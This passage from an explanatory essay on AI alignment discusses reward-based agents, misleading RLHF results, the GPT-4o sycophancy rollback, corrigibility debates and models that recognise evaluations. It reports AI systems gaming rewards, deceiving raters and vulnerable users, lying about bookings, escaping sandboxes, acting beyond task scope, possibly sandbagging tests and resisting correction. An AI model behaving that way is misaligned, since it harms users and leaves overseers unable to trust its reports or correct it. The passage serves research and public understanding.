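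Silver and Sutton's design has two levels. At the lower level, the agent tries to increase a reward that a neural network calculates from measured quantities. These could be heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken for a user who wants to get fitter, or exam results for one who wants to learn Spanish. At the upper level, the user's reported satisfaction adjusts how the network chooses and combines the measurements. Silver and Sutton hope this will let a small amount of human feedback direct a large amount of learning.

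Suppose the fitness reward starts as one point for every thousand steps. The agent gets its user out of bed at 4 a.m. to run, and the user takes 15,000 steps on five hours' sleep. The user complains, so the network starts to add two points for each hour of sleep. A day like that is now worth 25 points (15 + 10), while a day with 10,000 steps and eight hours' sleep is worth 26 (10 + 16), so the agent lets its user sleep in.

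Silver and Sutton apply the same reasoning to a well-known story in which an AI told to make paperclips uses up the whole Earth. They argue that people would show concern long before that, and the reward would change. On a Google DeepMind podcast, Silver imagined a system whose overall goal was human well-being and which understood signs of distress and happiness. He said it would change course "the moment it starts to create too many paperclips" and upset people, but added that he didn't claim to have the answers. Silver and Sutton also concede in their chapter that there is no guarantee of perfect alignment, and that agents working alone for long periods give people fewer chances to step in.

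Sutton has co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents of this kind that learn continually from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. Andrew Barto, who wrote a standard textbook on reinforcement learning with Sutton, hopes such agents can come to share their users' values, but "I don't have a prescription for it", he says in IBM's *Pioneering reinforcement learning researcher contemplates AI's future*.

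### Byrnes's reply

In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (April 2025), Byrnes argued that this plan would produce an agent with no concern for whether people live or die. He first objects that the agent could improve its measurements in ways the user never intended. If a wearable tracker counts steps, the agent can attach it to a paint shaker. If the tracker measures sleep, the agent can drug the user. It could also force the user to exercise all day under threat of death. An agent with five years to improve someone's Spanish could steal money to spend on the project, or bribe the examiner.

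In the fitness example, a shaker that registers 60,000 steps and a drug that causes 16 hours of sleep would together earn 92 points (60 + 32), while the healthy day earns 26. Changing the weights changes which trick scores highest, but some trick will still outscore real exercise as long as the reward counts tracked steps or hours asleep.

This is why Byrnes thinks the upper level doesn't help. He pictures a hundred measurements, such as body mass index, company profits and Facebook likes, and a second learning system that weights them based on presses of two buttons marked "good" and "bad". He calls the set of possible weightings a "100-dimensional snake pit". If every one of them leads to disaster when a powerful agent maximises it, a clever way of choosing between them makes no difference.

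Silver's distress signals are meant to avoid this problem, but an agent can cause people's reactions as well as respond to them. If the reward includes signs of happiness, the agent can get more reward by threatening people until they smile, or by altering them so that they always smile. Yudkowsky raised the same objection two decades earlier to Hibbard's design, which rewarded people's agreement.

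The snake pit argument depends on the agent being able to carry out these tricks before anyone stops it. A user who finds the tracker on a paint shaker will be annoyed, and the network will put less weight on steps. The upper level could therefore work much as Silver and Sutton describe while the agent is weak, but it stops working once the agent can hide the shaker or control the user's response.

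Byrnes also limits his argument to agents that get nearly all their behaviour from reinforcement learning. Language models first learn to imitate human writing, so he treats their apparent kindness as some evidence that they really are kind. By contrast, if an agent trained only on reward sees someone queue for ice cream, it learns that queueing is a way to get ice cream, but it doesn't come to feel that it ought to queue.

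Other people's reactions do successfully steer human learners, since children and adults both work hard for approval. But many people would get little pleasure from being admired for something they hadn't done. Byrnes attributes this to innate rewards that nobody yet knows how to write as code. He suggests that the brain's social rewards depend on what a person is thinking, as well as on the smiles they see. *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (Byrnes, 2025) calls one such reward "Approval Reward" and gives it a large role in human morality. Silver and Sutton's network takes in only the agent's interactions with the user and the world, so it provides no similar reward.

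### Objections to Byrnes

One commenter on the essay argued that ordinary human feedback would prevent most of these tricks. While its values were forming, an agent would be too weak to force people to approve of it, and clumsy attempts would earn disapproval, so it would learn to dislike coercion before it became capable of it. Byrnes replied that a chess program learns early that losing its queen is bad, but a strong program still finds the positions where giving up the queen wins the game. He argued that a learner good enough to run a company would explore just as widely.

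The answer shows that early lessons needn't last, but not that a lesson against coercion would be lost. A chess program gives up its queen because the queen is useful to it only for winning. If an agent had come to dislike coercion for its own sake, it would have a reason not to experiment with it, just as people avoid addictive drugs without trying them first. Byrnes himself uses the drug example to show that a learner can reject something its reward would favour.

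Another commenter thought that gaming the reward would make AI useless before it became dangerous. Agents would write papers that looked good and programs that didn't work, so companies would have to solve the problem to make any money. Byrnes replied that a company could avoid most of this by delaying the reward. In his example, the owner gives an AI $100,000 and promises to press a reward button if it turns the money into $1 billion. The owner waits a year before pressing it, to look for broken laws and other "funny business". The AI has an incentive to earn the money honestly until it can seize the button.

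He doesn't think the same method would work for research into AI alignment. The owner can see a billion dollars in a bank account, but experts have disagreed about alignment for years, so at least some of them must have found bad arguments convincing. An AI rewarded for persuading them would learn to be convincing, whether or not its arguments were good.

A third commenter suggested that someone sympathetic to Silver might reply that people will have time to improve the design before any agent can do irreparable harm. Byrnes expects repeated correction by developers to work well for a while and then fail.

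Sutton replied to the essay on X within a day. Elsewhere, he has publicly questioned whether people should be so worried. In a talk that Byrnes quotes, he pointed out that the AIs people worry about don't exist yet, and asked whether the threat comes from them or from people's fear of the unfamiliar. Byrnes objects that the chapter itself predicts what future agents will do by reasoning about how they learn, so the fact that they don't exist yet can't rule out reasoning about their motives in the same way. Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that Sutton argued in 2023 that giving advanced AI autonomy may one day be desirable, and even necessary.

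In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (Byrnes, 2026), an imaginary optimist who has read the earlier essay still asks for a positive reason to expect a ruthless AI. The request is fair, because the paint shaker example shows only that the reward permits bad behaviour, and Turner's work on reward gives some reason to doubt that training would always produce it. The experiments with language models are more direct evidence, because in several of them training did produce behaviour that pleased people without helping them.

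### When people make the same mistakes

Even without threats or drugs, a system can earn approval it doesn't deserve if people misjudge its work. Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that people make predictable errors when they rate an AI. A system that learns to predict their ratings accurately will therefore learn their errors too, and a system that maximises the ratings will look for cases where people overrate it.

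Suppose an honest answer deserves 7 out of 10 and a flattering one deserves 5, but each rating is randomly 3 points too high or too low. The honest answer then gets a 4 or a 10, and the flattering one gets a 2 or an 8. With one rating each, the flattering answer scores higher a quarter of the time. With a hundred ratings each, the errors almost cancel out, and the honest answer nearly always has the higher average.

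Now suppose raters judge the honest answer correctly but always add 3 points for flattery. The flattering answer gets 8 points and wins every time. Collecting more ratings only reinforces the wrong result.

A predictable error can do harm even when it is rare. Suppose raters score 1,000 possible answers out of 10. They score 999 correctly, none higher than 8, but give a 10 to one that deserves a 1. A model that finds the highest-rated answer will give the bad one.

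Developers add a further source of error when they train a reward model to imitate raters, since paying people to judge every answer would cost too much. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured its effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one large reward model in place of people, so that they could look up the "true" score of any answer. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements, and then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. The score from the small reward model kept rising, while the true score rose at first and then fell. When they simply picked the best of many answers, the true score closely followed this formula:

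true score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. The true score peaks when d is α/(2β), and the improvement is gone by the time d reaches α/β. The true score rose further before declining when the reward model was larger or trained on more data. Developers can limit the decline by stopping early or by penalising the model for moving too far, but both also limit how much it can learn from the feedback.

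### Raters who were misled

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training models on approval could lead them to fool real people. They trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, using rewards based on human judgement. Then they paid people to check work the models produced before and after training, without saying which was which.

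For the passages, 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to choose between two possible answers after reading the model's argument for one of them. For the programs, ten students with experience in the programming language had ten minutes and could run their own tests. The researchers already knew the right answers and paid more for correct judgements.

| Task | Reward used in training | Rise in approval | Checkers' error rate before | Checkers' error rate after |
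|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | A model of people's general preferences between chatbots | 9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Questions | A model of people's judgements on this task | 6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

After training, people approved of the models' answers more often, but the answers were hardly more accurate. In the second row, the checkers ended up doing worse than chance. The reward model in that row had learned from people who judged the arguments without a time limit, so careful ratings in training didn't prevent the problem.

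The models learned to select or invent evidence for wrong answers and to argue consistently for those answers. Their programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for. Students had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, and the trained model got better at passing tests like those but still failed on harder cases.

A detector that reads a model's internal activity had been almost perfect at catching a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did no better than chance here, perhaps because nobody had trained these models to deceive. The models were small, and the checkers had only three minutes to check a passage of about 5,000 tokens (several thousand words). With more time or better tools, they would probably have caught more errors. But people who use AI to save time often face similar limits.

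### Learning which users to mislead

A model usually has little information about individual paid raters, so it can exploit only the weaknesses most of them share. Users reveal much more about themselves. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines what a model might do with that information.

They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave each conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on these reactions, collected new conversations, and repeated the process until user satisfaction stopped rising. They used four settings:

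- **Therapy.** The user wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and likes to be encouraged. The model learned to encourage them.
- **Booking.** The user wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails where the user can't see it. The model learned to say that the booking had gone through.
- **Advice.** The user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and gives better ratings later if they try it and enjoy it. The model learned to leave out the risks.
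- **Politics.** The user has a strong opinion. The model learned to agree with it, however extreme it was.

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned it too.

Not everyone in therapy wants encouragement to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues reduced the share of users who did to 2%. The rest gave a thumbs-up to sound advice. The model learned to recognise the vulnerable 2% from background details, such as a tendency to depend on the chatbot, and encouraged only them to take drugs.

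Suppose 2 of every 100 users are vulnerable and give a thumbs-up only to harmful encouragement, while the other 98 give one only to sound advice. A model can get all 100 thumbs-up only by telling the two groups apart, so training on this feedback rewards it for doing so. Someone who then read 50 of its conversations at random would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. Standard tests for flattery and abusive language also missed the problem, because the model scored about the same on them as before training.

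The researchers tried two safeguards. First, they mixed in ordinary safety training, which made up as much as three-quarters of the data in some runs. This did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so the model looked safer than it was. Second, they had GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about tickets and instead began to talk users out of travelling, for example by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

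Williams and colleagues also let a trained model reason in private before it answered. It almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, although nobody had trained it on its reasoning. If that reasoning reflects what the model was doing, someone checking it for signs of bad intent might find only concern for the user.

All the users in the study were simulated and followed the researchers' instructions about what to like. The researchers acknowledge that the advice setting in particular was artificial. The study therefore shows what happens when a system is trained on a certain kind of feedback, but it can't show how many people give feedback like that.

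### The GPT-4o update

Six months later, OpenAI released an update to the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT that made it sycophantic, exposing many real users to a milder version of the problem. MacStories' *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* describes the model agreeing with users even about things that called for some pushback. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

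OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as accuracy, safety and helpfulness. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small change in the weights on reward signals can reverse which answer wins. Suppose a flattering reply scores 1 point less than a frank one on the main signal and 4 points more on users' ratings. The flattering reply loses by 0.5 points (0.9 − 0.4) if ratings make up 10% of the total reward, but wins by 0.5 points (1.2 − 0.7) if they make up 30%.

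OpenAI described this explanation as an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations, which can make sycophancy worse in some cases. The company has not published an experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings.

People's reactions misled OpenAI a second time when it decided whether to release the update. A small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it, and the automated tests looked good, though none of those required for release measured sycophancy. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI followed the users' reactions and released the update, which it later called "the wrong call".

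### Which faults people notice

Users' reactions also exposed the problem quickly. The release began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. That day its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was working on a fix, as FXStreet's *OpenAI ignored experts when it released overly agreeable ChatGPT* (2025) reports. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

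The ratings and the complaints came from the same user base, but a thumbs-up records whether someone liked one reply, while a complaint could reflect many. A compliment can be pleasant once and tiresome by the tenth time, and people who compared their conversations online could see that ChatGPT was praising everyone. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The complaints also went to staff, who could work out what users meant, whereas the ratings went straight into training.

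Flattery is an unusually easy fault to notice, because it appears in the conversation itself and nobody needs special knowledge to recognise it. Many of the faults in the experiments would take longer to come to light:

| Fault | Who would probably notice | When |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT flatters everyone | Many users | Within days |
| An assistant lies about a booking | The user | When the ticket doesn't arrive |
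| A program fails on unusual input | Whoever enters that input | Perhaps years later |
| An assistant talks someone out of a trip | Probably nobody | Perhaps never |
| A chatbot encourages a few vulnerable people | Their friends or family | After the harm is done |

Waiting for results before asking for a rating, the best part of Silver and Sutton's proposal, would help with some of these cases. A traveller who rates the booking assistant after the trip will give it a low rating if it falsely confirmed a booking. Similarly, Byrnes notes that people can tell an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one. Participants in Wen and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, had only minutes to judge an argument or a program, without having to live with the consequences. But waiting makes feedback slower and scarcer, and ratings still miss harm that people never connect with the AI. The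 person who stayed at home, for example, may remain grateful for the advice about the weather.

After the update, OpenAI said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should reduce flattery that people tire of, but it would do less for someone who has come to depend on a chatbot and is content with it for years. OpenAI also began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process and committed to blocking a release on its testers' judgement, even when users' ratings look good.

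OpenAI's later experiment with rewarding good traits suggests that judgements about conduct are a safer guide than judgements about how pleasant a reply is. Such rewards could still contain predictable errors, but scoring honesty doesn't reward telling people what they want to hear, unless the scorer mistakes that for honesty.

OpenAI could reverse the GPT-4o update within days because it had kept the earlier version and the model did nothing to stop the rollback. But restoring the old model couldn't undo any impulsive decisions people had already made with the new one's encouragement.

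## Can developers fix wrong goals by testing and retraining?

OpenAI dealt with GPT-4o's flattery as engineers deal with most faults. Its staff noticed the problem, looked for the cause, changed the system and added tests for next time. This repeating cycle is a feedback loop that people carry out. Training pushes a model towards whatever the reward measures, but developers who see a bad result can decide that the reward was wrong and change it, much as a person who feels cold can move away a lamp that is warming the thermostat.

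Finding and fixing faults has a good record in engineering. Early steam boilers exploded and early airliners crashed, and both became much safer because engineers studied the wreckage and changed the next design. The engineers rarely had a complete theory of what could go wrong beforehand. AI companies appeal to the same idea when they release models gradually, a policy OpenAI calls "iterative deployment". They hope to find each new kind of fault while models are still too weak for it to do great harm.

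According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, the company runs fixed sets of tests for known problems, such as models misleading users about obstacles. It also monitors models at work inside the company and gives other AI agents a lot of computing power to search for situations in which a model misbehaves. When those agents find a gap in the fixed tests, OpenAI writes a new test to fill it. In one case from internal use, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include security alerts and disabled them. Developers probably wouldn't have thought to test for that mistake before it happened.

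### Faults that developers have reduced

Anthropic's models have also become better at staying inside a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox and recorded how often models used files or credentials from outside it. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios and the later Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Another recent model, Claude Opus 5.5, did so in 3.3%.

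A drop of more than 90% is good evidence that capable models can be corrected. But Anthropic knew to look for this behaviour and could count how often it occurred, and a wrong goal may not produce behaviour that is as easy to find and count.

### The basin of attraction

A capable agent with a wrong goal might also hide its faults or resist retraining. Testing and retraining therefore require an agent that is at least roughly corrigible, meaning that it mostly accepts correction. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training models on people's preferences, argued that rough corrigibility would be enough, because the agent would then help developers fix its remaining faults.

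Suppose an assistant wants to act as its developers would prefer, but wrongly believes they want short reports rather than complete ones. It knows they want it to understand their preferences correctly. So it asks questions and welcomes corrections, and if it helps design its successor, it tries to give the successor a more accurate understanding of those preferences. An assistant that valued short reports for their own sake would have no reason to do any of this.

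Christiano called the range of agents that behave like the first assistant a broad "basin of attraction". A marble released anywhere on the side of a bowl rolls to the bottom, and developers would similarly only need to build an agent that starts somewhere in the basin. If an assistant misjudged its developers' wishes in 10% of its decisions, and each round of correction halved that share, five rounds would reduce it to about 0.3%.

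In 2024, Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, built a proposal called Corrigibility as Singular Target on the same idea. The AI's only goal would be to empower the people responsible for it, without manipulating them. It would have no other goal to protect, whereas an AI that also wanted to make the world good could have a reason to resist shutdown whenever it thought shutdown would make the world worse. Its deference also wouldn't depend on being uncertain about what people want, since an agent can lose that uncertainty as it learns.

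### Gillen's cargo ship

Gillen (2025), in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, argues that this process would stop too early. He imagines a builder who makes a cargo ship unlike any before it and promises the customer that it will survive a mid-ocean storm after ten years of wear. The builder can test it only on a lake, but the tests are cheap. The first ships leak or handle badly with certain loads. The builder fixes each fault, and soon the ship passes every test. The builder would then learn nothing more about storms from further tests on the lake.

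A competent shipbuilder would estimate the greatest stress ocean waves can cause, work out how strong each part must be, and test the parts separately. They would also allow for rust, sea life, collisions and mistakes by the crew. This requires a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake. Gillen thinks AI developers have no such theory for the changes their systems will go through. In his analogy, the storm corresponds to an AI having completed ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself with its engineers' approval, and thought hard about why it does what it does.

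He uses human psychology to suggest what the storm might expose. A person can have an ambition they have never noticed because it was never within reach. Someone else may have habits that please their parents, but drop those habits after examining them. A third person may do whatever an imagined mentor would approve of, but only on subjects where the mentor knows more than they do, so the mentor influences them less as they learn more. An ordinary test of good behaviour might reveal nothing wrong with any of these people.

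The easiest way to retrain a model out of bad behaviour is to add examples of it to the training data and penalise them. The behaviour goes away, but developers can't tell whether they have removed its cause or only taught the model to pass the test. If the fault is only hidden, they have also lost their evidence that it exists. Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, uses a simple mathematical model to argue that such a penalty can either fix a fault or hide it, and that rewarding honest reports of failure can help.

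Gillen describes the cycle as running out of fuel. The fuel is problems that developers can see, understand and know how to fix.

Defenders of testing and retraining can answer that every fault developers catch lowers the risk, and that better tools for looking inside models will help them catch more. Gillen agrees, but he expects the benefit to level off while a large risk remains. Developers could also move through the dangerous changes slowly, testing and retraining at each step. Gillen doubts this would help much, because by then the AI would be skilled at research and could recognise a test of its corrigibility and pass it.

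Another reply is that a more capable AI can do more of the correcting itself. Gillen answers that before the storm, the AI can only guess what will happen to it, just as its developers can. Once the storm has revealed a different goal, the AI may no longer want their help. One commenter asked why the AI couldn't notice the change as it started and tell someone. Gillen thought many such changes would be sudden, since a person who realises that a habit works against them usually stops endorsing it at once. The commenter replied that people often lose their religion gradually and have suspicions long before the final break. Gillen agreed that this was a decent analogy, with the developers as the pastor who tries to catch the doubts early.

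If goals do change gradually, developers have more to work with when they test and retrain than Gillen's main argument allows. Another commenter thought current training is very unlike what a very capable AI would meet in use, but expected some readers to reject the comparison with a ship. Those readers might think the ocean is so much like the lake that the builder could just make the ship twice as strong as the lake requires. OpenAI's experiment with good traits gives them some support, since training on conversations about health also reduced cheating on coding tests. But nobody can measure how well a goal will hold up in the way a shipbuilder, who knows that strength matters in a storm, can measure strength.

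Gillen concludes that trying to build a powerful corrigible AI through repeated testing and retraining will almost certainly fail. He reached this estimate by imagining in detail the flaws that could pass every available test, and he admits that searching for flaws can make them seem more likely than they are. His ship example supports the weaker conclusion that an AI that passes every test still carries an unknown risk of failure. The hopeful outcome he sees is that developers notice how badly they predict such failures, pause, and work on systems whose beliefs and desires people can read directly.

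### Harms finds flaws in his own proposal

Gillen persuaded Harms, among others. Late in 2025, Harms published a list of flaws in his own proposal, beginning with its mathematics. He had tried to define a person's power so that an AI could maximise it. His formula measures how much better the result would be, by the standards of values the person doesn't hold, if they acted on those values instead of their real ones.

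Suppose a diner really wants either pasta or curry, and orders either one, with all four combinations equally likely. By the standards of someone who wants a dish, getting it is worth 10 and getting the other is worth 0. Consider two robots:

- **The obedient robot** serves whatever the diner orders. It scores 10 − 0 = 10 when the order differs from the diner's real wish, and 10 − 10 = 0 when the two match. Its average score is 5.
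- **The destructive robot** obeys when the order and the wish differ, but serves something worth −100 to everyone when they match. It scores 10 − (−100) = 110 in the first case and −100 − (−100) = 0 in the second. Its average score is 55.

Real people usually order what they want, so the robot with the higher score would ruin nearly every dinner. Harms realised that an AI following his formula could have a reason to ruin the world in the same way. Dropping the subtraction would remove this flaw, but the AI might then gather power whenever a person's wishes were unclear. He discarded the formula but kept it as a warning. None of the researchers who had read his work seemed to have noticed the problem, which is a reason to be cautious about any untested definition of corrigibility.

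His second correction to the basin idea is that an AI can behave almost perfectly corrigibly and still need a large change to become perfectly corrigible. Perhaps a certain kind of neural network can become nearly corrigible but never fully so, and going further would mean building an almost entirely new system. A change that large could take the AI out of the basin.

Harms also came to agree with Gillen that the useful feedback would soon disappear. If a mechanic stops an engine from making a grinding noise, the cause may still be there. Driving the car will usually show whether it is, but the equivalent test of a powerful AI could itself be disastrous. Harms now thinks developers would need a good theory of how minds work to know beforehand what to look for.

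One commenter was less impressed by the second correction. Developers can take extra care over big changes, and they may be able to get by with small ones. The commenter worried more that training itself would push an AI out of the basin, because flattery may earn slightly more reward than honest deference. The experiments with users' ratings show that this pressure exists.

If developers could measure exactly how corrigible an AI was, they could reward every increase and keep moving it towards full corrigibility. But corrigibility depends largely on why an AI does something. Two assistants might both accept a correction, one because it wants its developers to be in charge and the other because it is waiting for a better moment to refuse.

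Harms still considers corrigibility a more promising target than human values as a whole, because it is simpler and a near miss might be recoverable. According to his interview with Rob Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, essentially nobody had tested the proposal by training a model on it, so the dispute over the basin rests almost entirely on argument.

### The first critical try

Shipbuilders also learned about storms by losing ships, but Yudkowsky objects to relying on testing and retraining because losing control of a superintelligence could leave nobody to learn from the failure. *AGI Ruin* calls the first attempt with these stakes the "first critical try". Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, ties the idea to the first moment, if one ever comes, when AI systems could kill or disempower all humans if they tried.

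In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), Yudkowsky compares the problem to launching space probes, which nobody can reach to repair. NASA's engineers had designed the Viking 1 lander to receive software updates from Earth so that they could fix problems remotely. In November 1982, after six years on Mars, it received an update meant to protect its ageing battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed its antenna, so engineers could no longer send it a correction. A round of retraining that accidentally made an AI less willing to accept further retraining would be a similar mistake.

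Another of his examples is the Mars Observer, which NASA lost three days before it was due to enter Mars orbit. Its builders understood the physics and had experience from earlier probes. The most likely explanation is that leaking vapours built up in its fuel lines over the eleven-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. Testing the probe in a vacuum chamber on Earth wouldn't have reproduced eleven months without gravity.

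Christiano complained in 2022 that Yudkowsky often went from saying that people must get alignment right on the first critical try to saying that they can't learn anything about it beforehand. Christiano expected people to learn a lot from ordinary experiments. Carlsmith adds that people sometimes succeed at complex things on the first attempt, such as the moon landing, by practising in safer situations that are similar enough. Yudkowsky's defenders say he never denied that people learn something from earlier failures, and that he asks whether they learn enough. Carlsmith agrees that a core part of the worry is whether any safe practice is similar enough to the first critical try. An AI that can't take over is in a different position from one that can, even if the two are otherwise very similar.

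Sam Marks, another researcher, suggested that AIs would try to deceive people before they were good at it, which would give developers chances to improve. That has largely happened. Developers have caught models cheating on tests and misleading users, and have used what they found to retrain those models. But these early failures came from systems that people could still switch off, so we can't tell from them whether a more capable system would fail as visibly.

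Byrnes gives a reason to think that testing and retraining would stop working as agents get better at planning. On this view, a capable planner treats correction as an obstacle, like a locked door or a missing file. It doesn't need a separate desire to survive, only a goal that the correction would replace, like the Maverick Nanny's. A weak planner may not think of resisting, or may try something clumsy that its developers notice, so they can still correct it.

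The argument applies only to agents whose goals would be harder to achieve after the correction. A planner that wanted its developers to stay in charge would see a broken off switch as an obstacle and try to repair it. Whether Byrnes's or Christiano's prediction about this skill comes true therefore depends on the agent's existing goal.

Getting through one critical try wouldn't end the danger either. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay points out that others would follow. If each new generation of AI had a 5% chance of causing an irreversible disaster, the chance of at least one disaster over ten generations would be 40%. If developers instead halved that risk with each generation, the total chance would stay below 10% however many generations followed. The cycle of testing and retraining is very valuable if it can keep lowering the risk this way. If Gillen is right, the risk would fall at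 first and then stop falling.

Christiano has become more worried since he described the basin. In lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he calls the available fixes "promising but partial" and says people may need to slow AI development or stop it on its present path. He puts the risk of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can, though he admits that no quantitative model supports such a number.

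### When models notice the test

The cycle can find only the faults that its tests reveal, and models increasingly suspect that they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The institute also studied other properties that help people oversee models, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many were weakening, some faster than expected.

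Other models show the same trend. In earlier tests by the same institute, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, according to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*. But it said it was being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%, so developers can't rely on models to tell them. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that OpenAI also saw more signs of this awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

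Passing tests could be much weaker evidence that a model has the right goal if the model can detect when it is being tested. Suppose developers think a model is equally likely to have the right goal or a wrong one. With the right goal it passes every test, and with a wrong goal it fails one test in ten. If it passes 50 independent tests, the odds that it has the right goal rise from even to about 194 to 1. Now suppose that a model with a wrong goal detects 96% of the tests and behaves perfectly on those. It then fails only one test in 250 overall, and passing all 50 raises the odds to about 1.2 to 1.

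The 96% figure doesn't mean that Mythos 5.2 behaves this way. A model can consider that something might be a test without being sure of it, and a model with good goals may notice tests too. Developers need to know whether the suspicion changes what the model does.

Studies have found conflicting effects of test awareness on models' behaviour. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that covert bad behaviour increased when researchers suppressed a model's awareness of testing, and decreased when they strengthened it. Ordinary tests would then make models look safer than they are. But OpenAI found that models that reason a lot about what a test is meant to measure heeded warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Its experiments suggest that the effect depends on what the model thinks the test measures. A model might ignore a warning if it believes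 the test measures persistence, but obey the same warning in real use. The models that did better in OpenAI's tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests still helped to rank them.

This uncertainty also affects the sandbox results. Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in the real world harder to predict. In a separate set of automated audits, Anthropic's investigators looked inside the models and judged that awareness of testing had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites these figures and criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour.

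Opus 5.5 broke out of the sandbox almost as rarely as Mythos 5.2, despite its lower score for awareness. This suggests that awareness doesn't explain the whole improvement, but the evidence is weak because the two sets of figures come from different tests. A better comparison would use the same scenarios with awareness suppressed, as in the work Hobbhahn describes.

In a similar case, Mythos 5 acted outside the scope of its task during a 2026 UK AISI security test, in ways that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine such runs out of 43. Newer models behaved better when researchers investigated, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from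 the models' awareness that they were being tested.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, advise against dismissing bad behaviour when a model believed that everything around it was simulated. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the test, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently went ahead in situations where, if the researchers asked directly, it said that its actions would harm real people. Such a belief is a weak reason to dismiss bad behaviour if the model adopts it whenever it is convenient.

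Anthropic acknowledges that its evidence is weaker if models know they are being tested. According to Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the company warns in its 2026 Risk Report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. They may also know more than researchers think about how they are monitored, which would make it harder to rule out that they could exploit gaps in the monitoring. The company adds that a model could deliberately do badly in a test of dangerous abilities, for instance to improve its chances of being released.

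Limited ability protects people too, since a model that can't escape its sandbox can do little harm outside it, whatever its goals. That protection shrinks as models become more capable. OpenAI accepts that evidence that justified confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next. Developers then need stronger evidence about their models' goals to stay as confident as they were, while the models are getting better at recognising the tests that provide this evidence.

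## Has anyone shown that no feedback loop could be enough?

When models recognise their tests, developers can look for better ones. Some researchers think this effort must eventually fail, because no feedback loop could keep a superintelligence safe. They go further than Yudkowsky, who expects disaster but doesn't think alignment is impossible in principle.

Arguments that no feedback loop could be enough often confuse the lack of a guaranteed success with certain failure. A surgeon can't guarantee that a patient will survive an operation, but that doesn't mean the patient will die. If failure were certain, the only safe choice would be never to build a superintelligence. But if failure is only possible, people need to know how large the risk is and how far they can reduce it.

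### Ashby's law of requisite variety

The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby found a limit that applies to every regulator, from a thermostat to a government. If the same response to two different disturbances always leads to different outcomes, a regulator needs a separate response for each disturbance to keep the outcome the same.

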